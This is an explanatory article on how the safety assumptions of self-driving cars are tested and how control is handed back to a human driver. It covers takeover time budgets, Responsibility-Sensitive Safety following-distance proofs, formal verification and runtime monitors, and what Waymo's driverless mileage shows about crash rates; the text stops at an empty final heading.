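# Testing the Assumptions of Self-Driving Cars and Handing Control Back to a Human Driver

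## What self-driving cars assume, and who takes over when they fail

A driving automation system is the hardware and software that steers a car, controls its speed, or does both, for more than a moment at a time. Some systems support a driver who keeps watching the road, while others do all the driving for part or all of a trip. Engineers design each system only for certain roads, speeds and weather. They also assume that its sensors work, that other people drive within limits and, in many cars, that a person will take over when the system can no longer drive safely. The car is safe only while these assumptions are true, so engineers have to find ways to check them and design how control returns to the driver.

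A car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while its driver reads. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the system cannot steer around it. Seven seconds before impact, when the lorry is about 194 metres away, a tone sounds and a message tells the driver to take the wheel. The tone and message are a takeover request, and the seven seconds are the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point at which the system can no longer cope. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the standard levels of automation, gives a similar example at lower speed, in which a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene it cannot pass and signals the driver, who steers around the wreck.

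A hard stop on dry asphalt, at a deceleration of about 8 m/s², takes v²/2a = 27.8²/16, or 48 metres. If the car holds its speed after the tone, the driver must be braking hard within 5.3 seconds. In that time the driver must hear the tone, put down the book, look up, find the lorry, choose between braking and changing lanes, and get a foot to the pedal. The driver has the full 5.3 seconds only if the tone sounds on time and the brakes can slow the car at about 8 m/s².

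### Five classes of assumption

Some of the assumptions concern operating conditions. The road has to be of the kind the engineers designed for, such as a motorway with lane markings that the camera can follow. If roadworks have left old and new markings crossing each other, the car may already be leaving its lane when the warning tone sounds. Engineers record the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions for which they designed the system as its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International also lists lighting, geography and the presence of roadside barriers as possible conditions. The system works as designed only when every condition in its ODD is met at once, so a dry, well-marked motorway at night is outside the ODD of a system built for daylight.

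The driver gets the full seven seconds only if the car's sensors recognise a stationary lorry from 194 metres away. If low sun cuts that range to 120 metres, the driver gets 4.3 seconds.

Self-driving cars also make assumptions about the vehicle's dynamics, above all the grip of the tyres. The 48-metre stop assumes a dry road. At 4 m/s², a plausible figure for a slippery wet surface, the car needs 96 metres. At 2 m/s², on packed snow, it needs 193 metres, which is the entire distance to the lorry and leaves the driver no room to react.

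Self-driving cars also assume that other road users will behave within limits. A driver who swerves into the next lane assumes that nobody is approaching in it at very high speed. A car doing 180 km/h gains 22 metres a second on one doing 100 km/h, and closes a 60-metre gap in less than three seconds.

The last class of assumptions is that a human can take over, meaning that someone is in the driver's seat, awake, and able to notice the request to take over and handle the car well once in control. Engineers have the least influence over this assumption because it depends on a person rather than on something they build.

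Checking the classes one at a time is not enough, because their effects compound. A driver has 2.6 seconds before a hard stop must begin if only the sensor range is shortened, and 3.5 seconds if only the road is wet. With both, the driver has less than one second. A fast, attentive driver might survive either condition alone but would almost certainly not survive the two together.

To argue that a car is safe, a developer has to show that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context, and the ODD is the usual description of that context (Skoglund and Thorsén, 2025, *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*). *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* describes how a narrow ODD reduces what the testing and the safety case must cover. A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably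 safe for a stated use. But the developer must then also show that the car will not leave its ODD, even if snow begins to fall in the middle of a trip.

### A correct system with a false assumption

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether that specification, including its assumptions, fits the real world and the real need. A system can pass one completely and fail the other, though people often confuse the two.

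Suppose the specification for the car above requires a takeover request at least seven seconds before the car would reach any stationary obstacle. The engineers chose seven because they assumed that every driver would be braking hard within five. Testers stage ten thousand blocked lanes, and the tone sounds on time in each, so the car passes verification. Then a real driver, absorbed in a film, takes six seconds to brake. By then the car has travelled 167 metres and is 28 metres from the lorry. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the lorry at about 65 km/h.

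The error was in what the engineers believed about people before anyone wrote the code, so an investigator would find no failed component or software fault. The car would also have passed another ten million runs of the same test. Possible remedies include asking the driver to take over earlier, using a camera to check whether the driver is attentive, and having the car brake on its own. Each requires a change to the specification, and someone must first discover that the change is needed.

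In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) think developers cannot simply write down the right assumptions at the start, because they cannot foresee every situation a car will meet over its lifetime. The position paper comes from a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig and four companies, including Mercedes-Benz. Careful study of the road environment reduces the uncertainty but never removes it, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The group therefore wants developers to document their assumptions, to verify, validate and where necessary update them for as long as the system is in use, and in severe cases to ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

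Nolte and colleagues also argue that these problems do not all come from machine learning, because the open world is difficult for any system that has to drive in it. Learned components do add difficulties of their own, since engineers cannot read their inner workings and a slight change in input can produce a large change in output. But the example of the film-watching driver supports the broader argument, because a seven-second rule in a few lines of hand-written code would have failed that driver in the same way.

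### Who watches, and who is the fallback

How much a car relies on its assumption about the human driver depends on its level of automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). The levels that matter for handing back control are 2, 3 and 4. They differ in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who must respond when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD).

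| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, throughout | The driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | The car, within its ODD | The car | The car |

At Level 2, a driver who is reading is already at fault, because they should have been watching the road, seen the lorry and braked without waiting for a tone. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to read, and the system is working as intended when it gives them seven seconds to take over. At Level 4, the driver could be asleep, because the car has to bring itself to a safe stop whether or not anyone responds.

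The line between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp in practice than in the table. When nobody takes over, many Level 3 cars can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the system's own action to reach a safer state, usually a controlled stop. SAE International allows for this, but a Level 3 system is not guaranteed to be able to do it everywhere in its ODD. For example, it might pull onto a clear hard shoulder but have no such option where there is no shoulder. Without that guarantee, the safety argument still depends partly on the driver.

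A level in this scheme describes the role that the manufacturer's design expects of the human. A driver who neglects to watch a Level 2 car is still expected to watch it, so calling a car "Level 2" states an assumption about its driver and is not based on observing drivers. A higher level also does not necessarily require more advanced engineering. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather would need far more capable technology.

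In late 2026 the systems in everyday use are mostly at Levels 2 and 4. Level 2 is no longer limited to the motorway. Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, drove in San Francisco with a Mercedes system designed to drive from door to door. At Level 4, Waymo's robotaxis had reached 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. In Europe, Mercedes and BMW have given up Level 3 for now (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). In China, BYD is testing it at up to 120 km/h, but only in its own test cars (Matta, *BYD gegen Mercedes*).

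### Handovers with and without a signal

For most private owners, then, the handover that matters is the Level 2 one, and it may come with no signal. In an announced handover, the system detects that it is reaching a limit and issues a takeover request, but in an unannounced one the driver has to notice the failure. Researchers call this kind of failure a silent failure. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Predicting takeover response*, their study of cars whose automatic lane keeping fails without any alert. Hussain, Large and Harvey explain that the system gives no alert because it does not detect that it cannot do its job. A louder alarm would not fix this, since nothing triggers the alarm.

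If a Level 2 car's camera fails to recognise the lorry, the driver, who is watching as the design expects, still sees it in good time. But the car normally brakes for obstacles by itself. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², a working car would start to slow 129 metres from the lorry, 4.6 seconds before it would reach it at full speed. Until then, a failed car behaves identically, so a driver who trusts the system has no reason to step in. A hard stop has to begin at least 1.7 seconds before impact, which leaves the driver 2.9 seconds to notice the absence of a slight deceleration and start braking.

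The distinction does not match the levels exactly. A driver-support system may display a fault message just as it switches off, so the driver is alerted but has no time budget. Even at Level 3, where the driver may be absorbed in a book, SAE International expects the driver to notice and act on certain evident failures that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part.

### Bainbridge's ironies

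Taking over can be hard even for someone who drives well every day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate: watching a machine that nearly always works, and stepping in when it does not.

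People do both tasks badly, for reasons that the automation itself creates. Physical skills decay without use, particularly the timing and size of control movements, so an expert who has spent long enough watching may have become a novice. Yet people have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. They also need time to understand the current situation. Plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has minimal information. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm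 is broken.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so everything looks normal until the controller can no longer compensate. A car might, for example, steer against a slowly deflating tyre. This is why she holds that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and driving differs from running a chemical plant. Someone whose system works only in traffic jams still drives by hand the rest of the time, and a lorry across the lane is easier to understand than a wall of dials. The argument about decaying skill is therefore weak for systems with a narrow operational design domain (ODD) and stronger for those with a wider one. The argument about missing information applies from the first day, because plant operators allowed themselves at least fifteen minutes to catch up and the driver who is reading has seven seconds. Bainbridge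 thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, a seven-second handover looks doubtful unless the car can also stop by itself.

Researchers now describe a driver who is reading as "out of the loop". Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, traced the phrase to a 1972 patent on aircraft control and found that it had since been used inconsistently, sometimes for drivers with their hands off the wheel and sometimes for drivers not paying attention to the road. They defined a driver in the loop as one who controls the car and monitors the situation, a driver on the loop as one who only monitors, and a driver out of the loop as one who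 does neither. Level 2 requires the driver to stay on the loop for hours, while Level 3 lets the driver leave it but requires a return within the time budget. It was still unclear in 2018 how much being out of the loop harms a driver's response. Merat and colleagues, who came from universities, carmakers and a US government agency, described the harm as commonly suggested "but currently without concrete evidence". Researchers have since run many simulator experiments to measure it.

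## Mathematical proofs and the assumptions they rest on

Ten thousand staged tests of a blocked lane provide direct evidence about only those ten thousand cases. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including cases nobody has tried. Like the tests, a proof relies on assumptions, and if one of its conditions is false, the car can be unsafe even though the proof is valid. But a proof requires engineers to write the conditions down, and they can then calculate how many metres each one adds to or subtracts from the distance the car needs.

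### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by other people. They did not require it to avoid every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into formulas. The car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something others give, must take care where the view is limited, and must avoid any crash it can without causing another.

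The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the lead car, traveling at speed w, brakes at its hardest rate, B. The rear car, traveling at speed v, takes time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b, the hardest braking its engineers can guarantee.

During the response time the rear car covers vρ at its original speed, plus ½aρ² because it is speeding up. By then it is travelling at v + aρ, and stopping from that speed takes (v + aρ)²/2b. The lead car covers w²/2B before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more road. The minimum distance is therefore

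d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The table works it out for two cars at 27.8 m/s (100 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a lead car that can brake at 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| vρ | Travel during the response | 27.8 m | 27.8 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel from accelerating | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
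| (v + aρ)²/2b | Own braking distance | 111.0 m | 148.0 m |
| −w²/2B | Lead car's braking distance | −48.3 m | −48.3 m |
| d | Minimum following distance | 91.5 m | 128.5 m |

The last column represents a wet road. The lead car's braking figure stays at 8 m/s² because that car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch. The required distance grows by 37 metres, although the formula and its proof are the same. If the following car stays 91.5 metres behind because its engineers assumed it would brake at 4 m/s², but its brakes deliver only 3 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped lead car at about 54 km/h.

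Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first show that if the lead car brakes harder than the follower, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. They then use induction to cover the whole trip. Before any collision, the gap must fall below d. Once it does, the car has ρ seconds to start braking at b or more, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of d rules out a collision during that interval, and the argument then repeats, so the result holds for a trip of any length. The car can also calculate its permitted acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit.

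A higher B makes the assumption about the lead car safer but the driving more timid. With no limit on B, the last term vanishes and the distance becomes 139.8 metres, as if every car ahead were already standing still. Even 91.5 metres is 3.3 seconds of travel, whereas a common rule of thumb is two seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values and suggested that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

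### Friction, slopes and uncertain measurements

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the most detailed critique. Koopman was a safety researcher, Osyk a colleague at the same firm, and Weast an engineer at Intel, which then owned Mobileye and supported the work. The paper confirms the distance formula for common situations but identifies a case that it misses. If the follower can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead vehicle, perhaps a loaded lorry, at only 4 m/s², with the other values as before, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the follower would stop well short of the lorry's final position. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres in the first second and by another 4.5 metres before the speeds match, so if the vehicles start less than 7.5 metres apart, they collide while they are still braking. The 2017 proof had excluded this case by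 assuming that the lead car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula to cover it.

Their larger objection is that b and B are not constants. On a flat road where the tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.9 m/s². On a 10% descent, gravity reduces this to about 2.9, so a hill can be as harmful as the rain in the table. Tight bends also reduce b because the tyres use part of their grip to turn, and overheated brakes, puddles and worn tread reduce it further. B may be higher than expected if the driver ahead has fitted better tyres or brakes. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for example if the leader brakes on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

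The car also has to measure these things, and any series of sensor readings has a small chance of being badly wrong. Repeated readings reduce that chance, but Koopman and colleagues doubted that a car could take enough of them in the time it has. Some events break the assumptions, such as a lead car swerving away to reveal a stationary lorry. With the dry-road values, the car needs 139.8 metres to stop for the lorry, and it may have been following the lead car at a distance of 91.5 metres.

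Using the worst value everywhere makes the car useless. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a half-second response, Koopman and colleagues calculated a following distance of 40.5 metres for two cars with good grip and 695.3 metres for a follower on ice behind a car with good grip. They proposed dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, which they called micro-ODDs. Engineers would prove a distance safe within each region, and the car would switch regions as conditions changed. It might switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather, and test its brakes from time to time.

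The paper concedes that this does not remove the uncertainty but moves it into the choice of region, where engineers can treat it as a matter of probability. That is clearer, but a car that fails to detect ice on a bridge will still follow at 40 metres, a distance proved safe only for a dry road.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers learned software that estimates the friction under the lead car. Underestimating this friction is dangerous because the lead car then stops sooner than expected. For the follower's own tyres, the dangerous error is an overestimate. Engineers therefore cannot be cautious by rounding down a single friction figure for both cars.

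### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

B depends on physics, but it is also an assumption about what a stranger will do. The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, addressed such assumptions in IEEE 2846-2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a driver approaching a pedestrian. The pedestrian could jump into the road at any moment, but a driver who planned for that would crawl past every pavement, so drivers rely on experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable. For a list of scenarios, the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. When one car follows another, for example, one assumption is a limit on how hard the lead car brakes.

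Developers still have to choose the numbers, and two who consider the same assumption can get different results. In the dry-road example, setting the lead car's braking at 6 m/s² gives a distance of 75 metres, while setting it at 9 m/s² gives 97 metres. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) offers methods for finding values, updating them as a situation unfolds and checking them against the safety model's output. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the method of the 2022 standard to extract bounds for such assumptions from recorded traffic. Recordings are a sensible start, but they contain little panic braking, so they provide the fewest observations for the most important bound.

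IEEE's Working Group for ADS Behavioral Safety says the standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and that compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A developer can therefore meet the standard with a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. A 2025 amendment keeps both limits on the standard.

### Proving a car that decides and moves

The RSS proof is an argument on paper, and a reader can overlook a gap in it, as the case of the badly braking lorry shows. Software can check such proofs line by line. A car is a hybrid system, meaning that its computer makes decisions at separate moments while the car moves continuously. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover developed by the computer scientist André Platzer and collaborators, handles both. The user describes the car and its surroundings in a short program that mixes commands with equations of motion, then states a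 property that must hold after every possible run.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for a car following another in a single lane. In each pass of the program's loop, the car ahead can take any acceleration within its physical limits. The controller chooses an acceleration for the following car, at least once every T seconds, and then both cars move. If the chosen acceleration fails a safety condition, the controller brakes instead.

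The loop can run forever, so nobody can check every pass. Prebet and colleagues instead used an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each pass. Their invariant is roughly that the car could still stop behind the other one if it braked now. They proved that if this holds at the start, no collision ever occurs, even if the response time and braking force vary within their bounds. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in about 15 seconds.

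With a T of 1 second and the dry-road values, the safety condition allows an acceleration of 2 m/s² only if the gap exceeds 91.5 metres, which is exactly the RSS distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) had already used KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS rule for following another car is both safe and optimal. The arithmetic of following distances is therefore about as secure as mathematics can make it, and the remaining doubt is about the input values.

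### Checking the real car against the model

Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives a joking example of renaming a proof about a bouncing ball to "car" and running it again. The proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any actual car safer. To connect a proof to a real machine, Platzer and Stefan Mitsch developed ModelPlex, a method that derives a runtime monitor from the proved model. The monitor is a formula over the values just before and after each step. If sensor readings and control choices satisfy the formula, the proof applies to that step.

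The two cars are again travelling at 27.8 m/s, now 85 metres apart, and the rear car's neural network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor first checks that emergency braking would still prevent a collision. Braking at 4 m/s², the rear car needs 96.6 metres to stop, and the lead car needs 48.3, so the 85-metre gap is more than the 48.3 metres required. The monitor then checks whether the proposed acceleration is safe. The rear car might accelerate for a full second before the network runs again, which would take 28.8 metres and leave it needing another 111.0 to stop. The required gap is therefore 28.8 + 111.0 − 48.3 = 91.5 metres, which is more than the actual 85, so the monitor rejects the acceleration.

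A simple monitor then makes the car brake. A more permissive version, called a shield, instead checks the network's next choice. Here that choice is to hold a steady speed, which requires 76.1 metres, so the shield allows it.

ModelPlex can check the car's motion as well as its decisions. The model requires a braking car to lose at least 4 m/s in the following second. If the speed falls only from 27.8 to 24.8 m/s, the brakes are delivering 3 m/s², the model no longer describes this car, and the monitor reports a violation. But the car can discover this only by braking, which is also its emergency option. At a gap of 60 metres, the first check would have found enough room, but brakes of 3 m/s² need 80.5 metres. This strengthens the case for occasionally testing the brakes, as Koopman and colleagues suggest.

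Real sensors also cannot measure everything in the formula. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to systems where sensors can measure only part of the state. Checking the readings themselves, especially those from learned perception, is a separate task.

Prebet and colleagues tried the method on a neural network trained in a highway simulator. When the lead car made emergency stops and the following car had only its guaranteed braking power, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the monitor or the shield, it crashed in none. During training, the network had rarely encountered a car braking hard and had always had full braking power, so it had learned to drive in easier conditions than those in the specification.

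They then trained a second network with frequent emergency stops. It drove 1,000 test runs without a crash, so anyone relying on those runs would have approved it. But a verification tool found more than 11,000 regions of input in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

The exercise exposed faults in the simulator too. Its default "brake" command could make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the current one. In some runs the car crashed despite full braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in finer time steps. The simulated motion differed so much from the model that a full check of the motion would have switched the shield off in most situations, so Prebet and colleagues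 had to relax the check. They blamed the simulator because a written specification supported their model, but noted that such documents are not always available. Without one, engineers would know only that the model and the simulator did not match.

### Contracts between components and with the driver

A whole car is too complicated for a single proof of this kind. Engineers can divide the work with assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behavior as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) proves a driving system safe by combining such contracts. *Failure-Tolerant Contract-Based Design of an Automated Valet Parking System* (2021) shows that contracts can also cover an entire working system by verifying each module of a driverless car park and then the complete system.

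In the example of the lorry on the motorway, the sensors guarantee detection of a stationary obstacle at 194 metres. On that assumption, the planning software guarantees a takeover request seven seconds before impact. The driver's contract guarantees hard braking within 5.3 seconds, and the brakes guarantee a deceleration of 8 m/s². Each guarantee is an assumption in another contract, and together they imply that the car stops in time. If the sensor engineers can guarantee only 120 metres, the planning software's assumption fails, and simple arithmetic shows this before anyone builds the car.

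*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) includes the driver in its mathematics as a response time of T steps. The car must ask the driver to take over at least T steps before any unsafe state and keep driving correctly in the meantime. The algorithm first looks for a controller that works whatever the surroundings do, in which case no driver is necessary. If it finds none, it works out the moves by which other road users could force a failure. It discards the situations too close to failure for a driver to help. Among the earlier ones, it finds the set of moves to watch for that scores lowest on a measure reflecting how likely failure is and how long the driver would have to drive.

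In the paper's example, a car has to follow another without losing sight of it, but a third car can slip in between and block the view. With T, the driver's warning time, set to one step, the algorithm found three moves that should trigger a request to take over. A slower driver needs a larger T, which makes the requests earlier and more of them unnecessary, because more of the situations would have resolved themselves. Even with a proof, designers still have to choose between late requests and unnecessary ones.

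The driver's contract covers only response time. Li and colleagues allowed the driver to do anything after taking over, so the guarantee doesn't cover takeover performance, meaning how well the driver then handles the car. They cited reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds from a 1982 source, published long before drivers could legally read while the car drove itself.

People outside the car may not keep to a contract either, and the valet parking study left human-driven cars for future work. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) widens the assumptions to include drivers who do not always obey the law. Engineers need data on real drivers to choose T for the person in the driver's seat, unless a guaranteed minimal risk manoeuvre means the proof no longer depends on that person keeping to the contract.

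### Proofs about learned driving

Many newer systems use end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and speed. These systems have no separate modules to write contracts for. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that formal verification of these networks is far less developed than testing on benchmarks.

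One response is to check the network's commands without changing the network itself. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard with five rules, taken from RSS and from a simple model of cornering. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest safe one. Task success rose by 15% without retraining. But the guard relies on the driving model's signals to represent the scene, so if the model fails to detect the lorry, nothing triggers the guard.

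In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to prove a property of the network itself. They trained small steering networks in a simulator, on a highway and an urban arterial road, at a constant 20 mph. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another also in fog, at night and in low sun. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. They calculated from the car's speed and geometry that a steering error of about 0.84 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, would bring it to the edge of its lane.

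The proof uses one clear image and one image in a condition such as fog for each of many points on the route, and treats every blend of the two as a possible input. A method called bound propagation uses the network's weights to calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain its steering output for every blend. The worst deviation, averaged along the route, had to stay within the limit. The calculation took minutes for the arterial road, where testing just ten strengths of fog at each of the 133 points would require 10¹³³ combinations.

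On the highway, every verification result matched what happened when the networks drove. On the arterial road, the network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed verification. Verification was stricter than any test drive the simulator could run, and some pattern of fog or darkness varying from point to point could push the network out of its lane.

For the network trained only in clear conditions, the calculated error was 0.69 times the permitted limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times the limit in full-strength low sun. At intermediate strengths, it rose to 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues take this as a sign of failures hidden between the test cases, and note that the car left its lane on every lap. But those laps were driven at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the errors at intermediate strengths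 cannot explain the lane departures. The limit must have left out something that affects whether the car stays in its lane. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

The guarantee also covers fog only when it is modeled as a blend of two simulated images. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard physical formula for fog. It produced convincing images, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with random movement, which two fixed images cannot represent.

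## What miles driven can and cannot show

On a public road the rain, fog and other drivers are real, so engineers don't have to model them. They can count what goes wrong over a known number of miles and work out an upper limit on how often it happens. But the worst events are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way without one before engineers can conclude much about how often they happen.

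### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a dangerous event happens at random, r times per mile on average, and what happens on one mile has no effect on the next. The number of events in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the event is rarer than r, an engineer needs a clean record so long that a car with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

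e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Showing that an event is rarer than once in 1,000 miles therefore takes about 3,000 miles without it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads, using a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. The human rate has since varied between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the required distance falls to 214 million miles.

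Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes far fewer miles. On an engineers' mailing list, Peter Bishop read a figure of one million miles off Kalra and Paddock's graph. At 10,000 miles each, 100 cars could drive that in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

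A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Before the test begins, the engineer has to decide how many deaths it will allow. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that extending a test that has already failed gives an unsafe car extra chances to pass. If the developer modifies the car after the failure, the count starts again from zero.

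This shows only that the car is no worse than the average human driver. Showing that it is better usually takes far more driving. If a car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it would be expected to cause 80 deaths over a distance in which 100 people would die at the human rate. But chance alone moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so 80 is only just outside the normal range. Over 275 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 3 at the human rate and 2.4 for the car, a difference too small to detect. A test with 95% confidence and a four-in-five chance of passing a car this good would need about 13 billion miles, enough for about 144 deaths at the human rate. A car with a death rate 80% below the human rate would need about 580 million miles.

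Kalra and Paddock concluded that driving by test fleets alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. Ten years later, one company has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles, mostly while carrying paying passengers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

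| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rate is known exactly, so they reflect only chance variation in the counts.

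Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, covering passenger vehicles in the same counties and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator records each of its cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the comparable figure. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad compared with human drivers as it is.

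An earlier version of the comparison was peer reviewed. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Waymo staff, analysed 56.7 million miles and found that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Those with injuries fell by 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%. In the 2026 figures, rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all US operators. The driverless car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it hit the vehicle ahead, while for human-driven cars the two are equally common.

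The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty range for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

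The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. Waymo reports a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%). These are different outcomes, so both could be right. But Waymo's cars had nearly the same injury-crash rate in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), while the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Most of the difference between Waymo's two percentages therefore comes from the benchmark, so the city figures deserve less weight than the total.

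### Objections to the comparison

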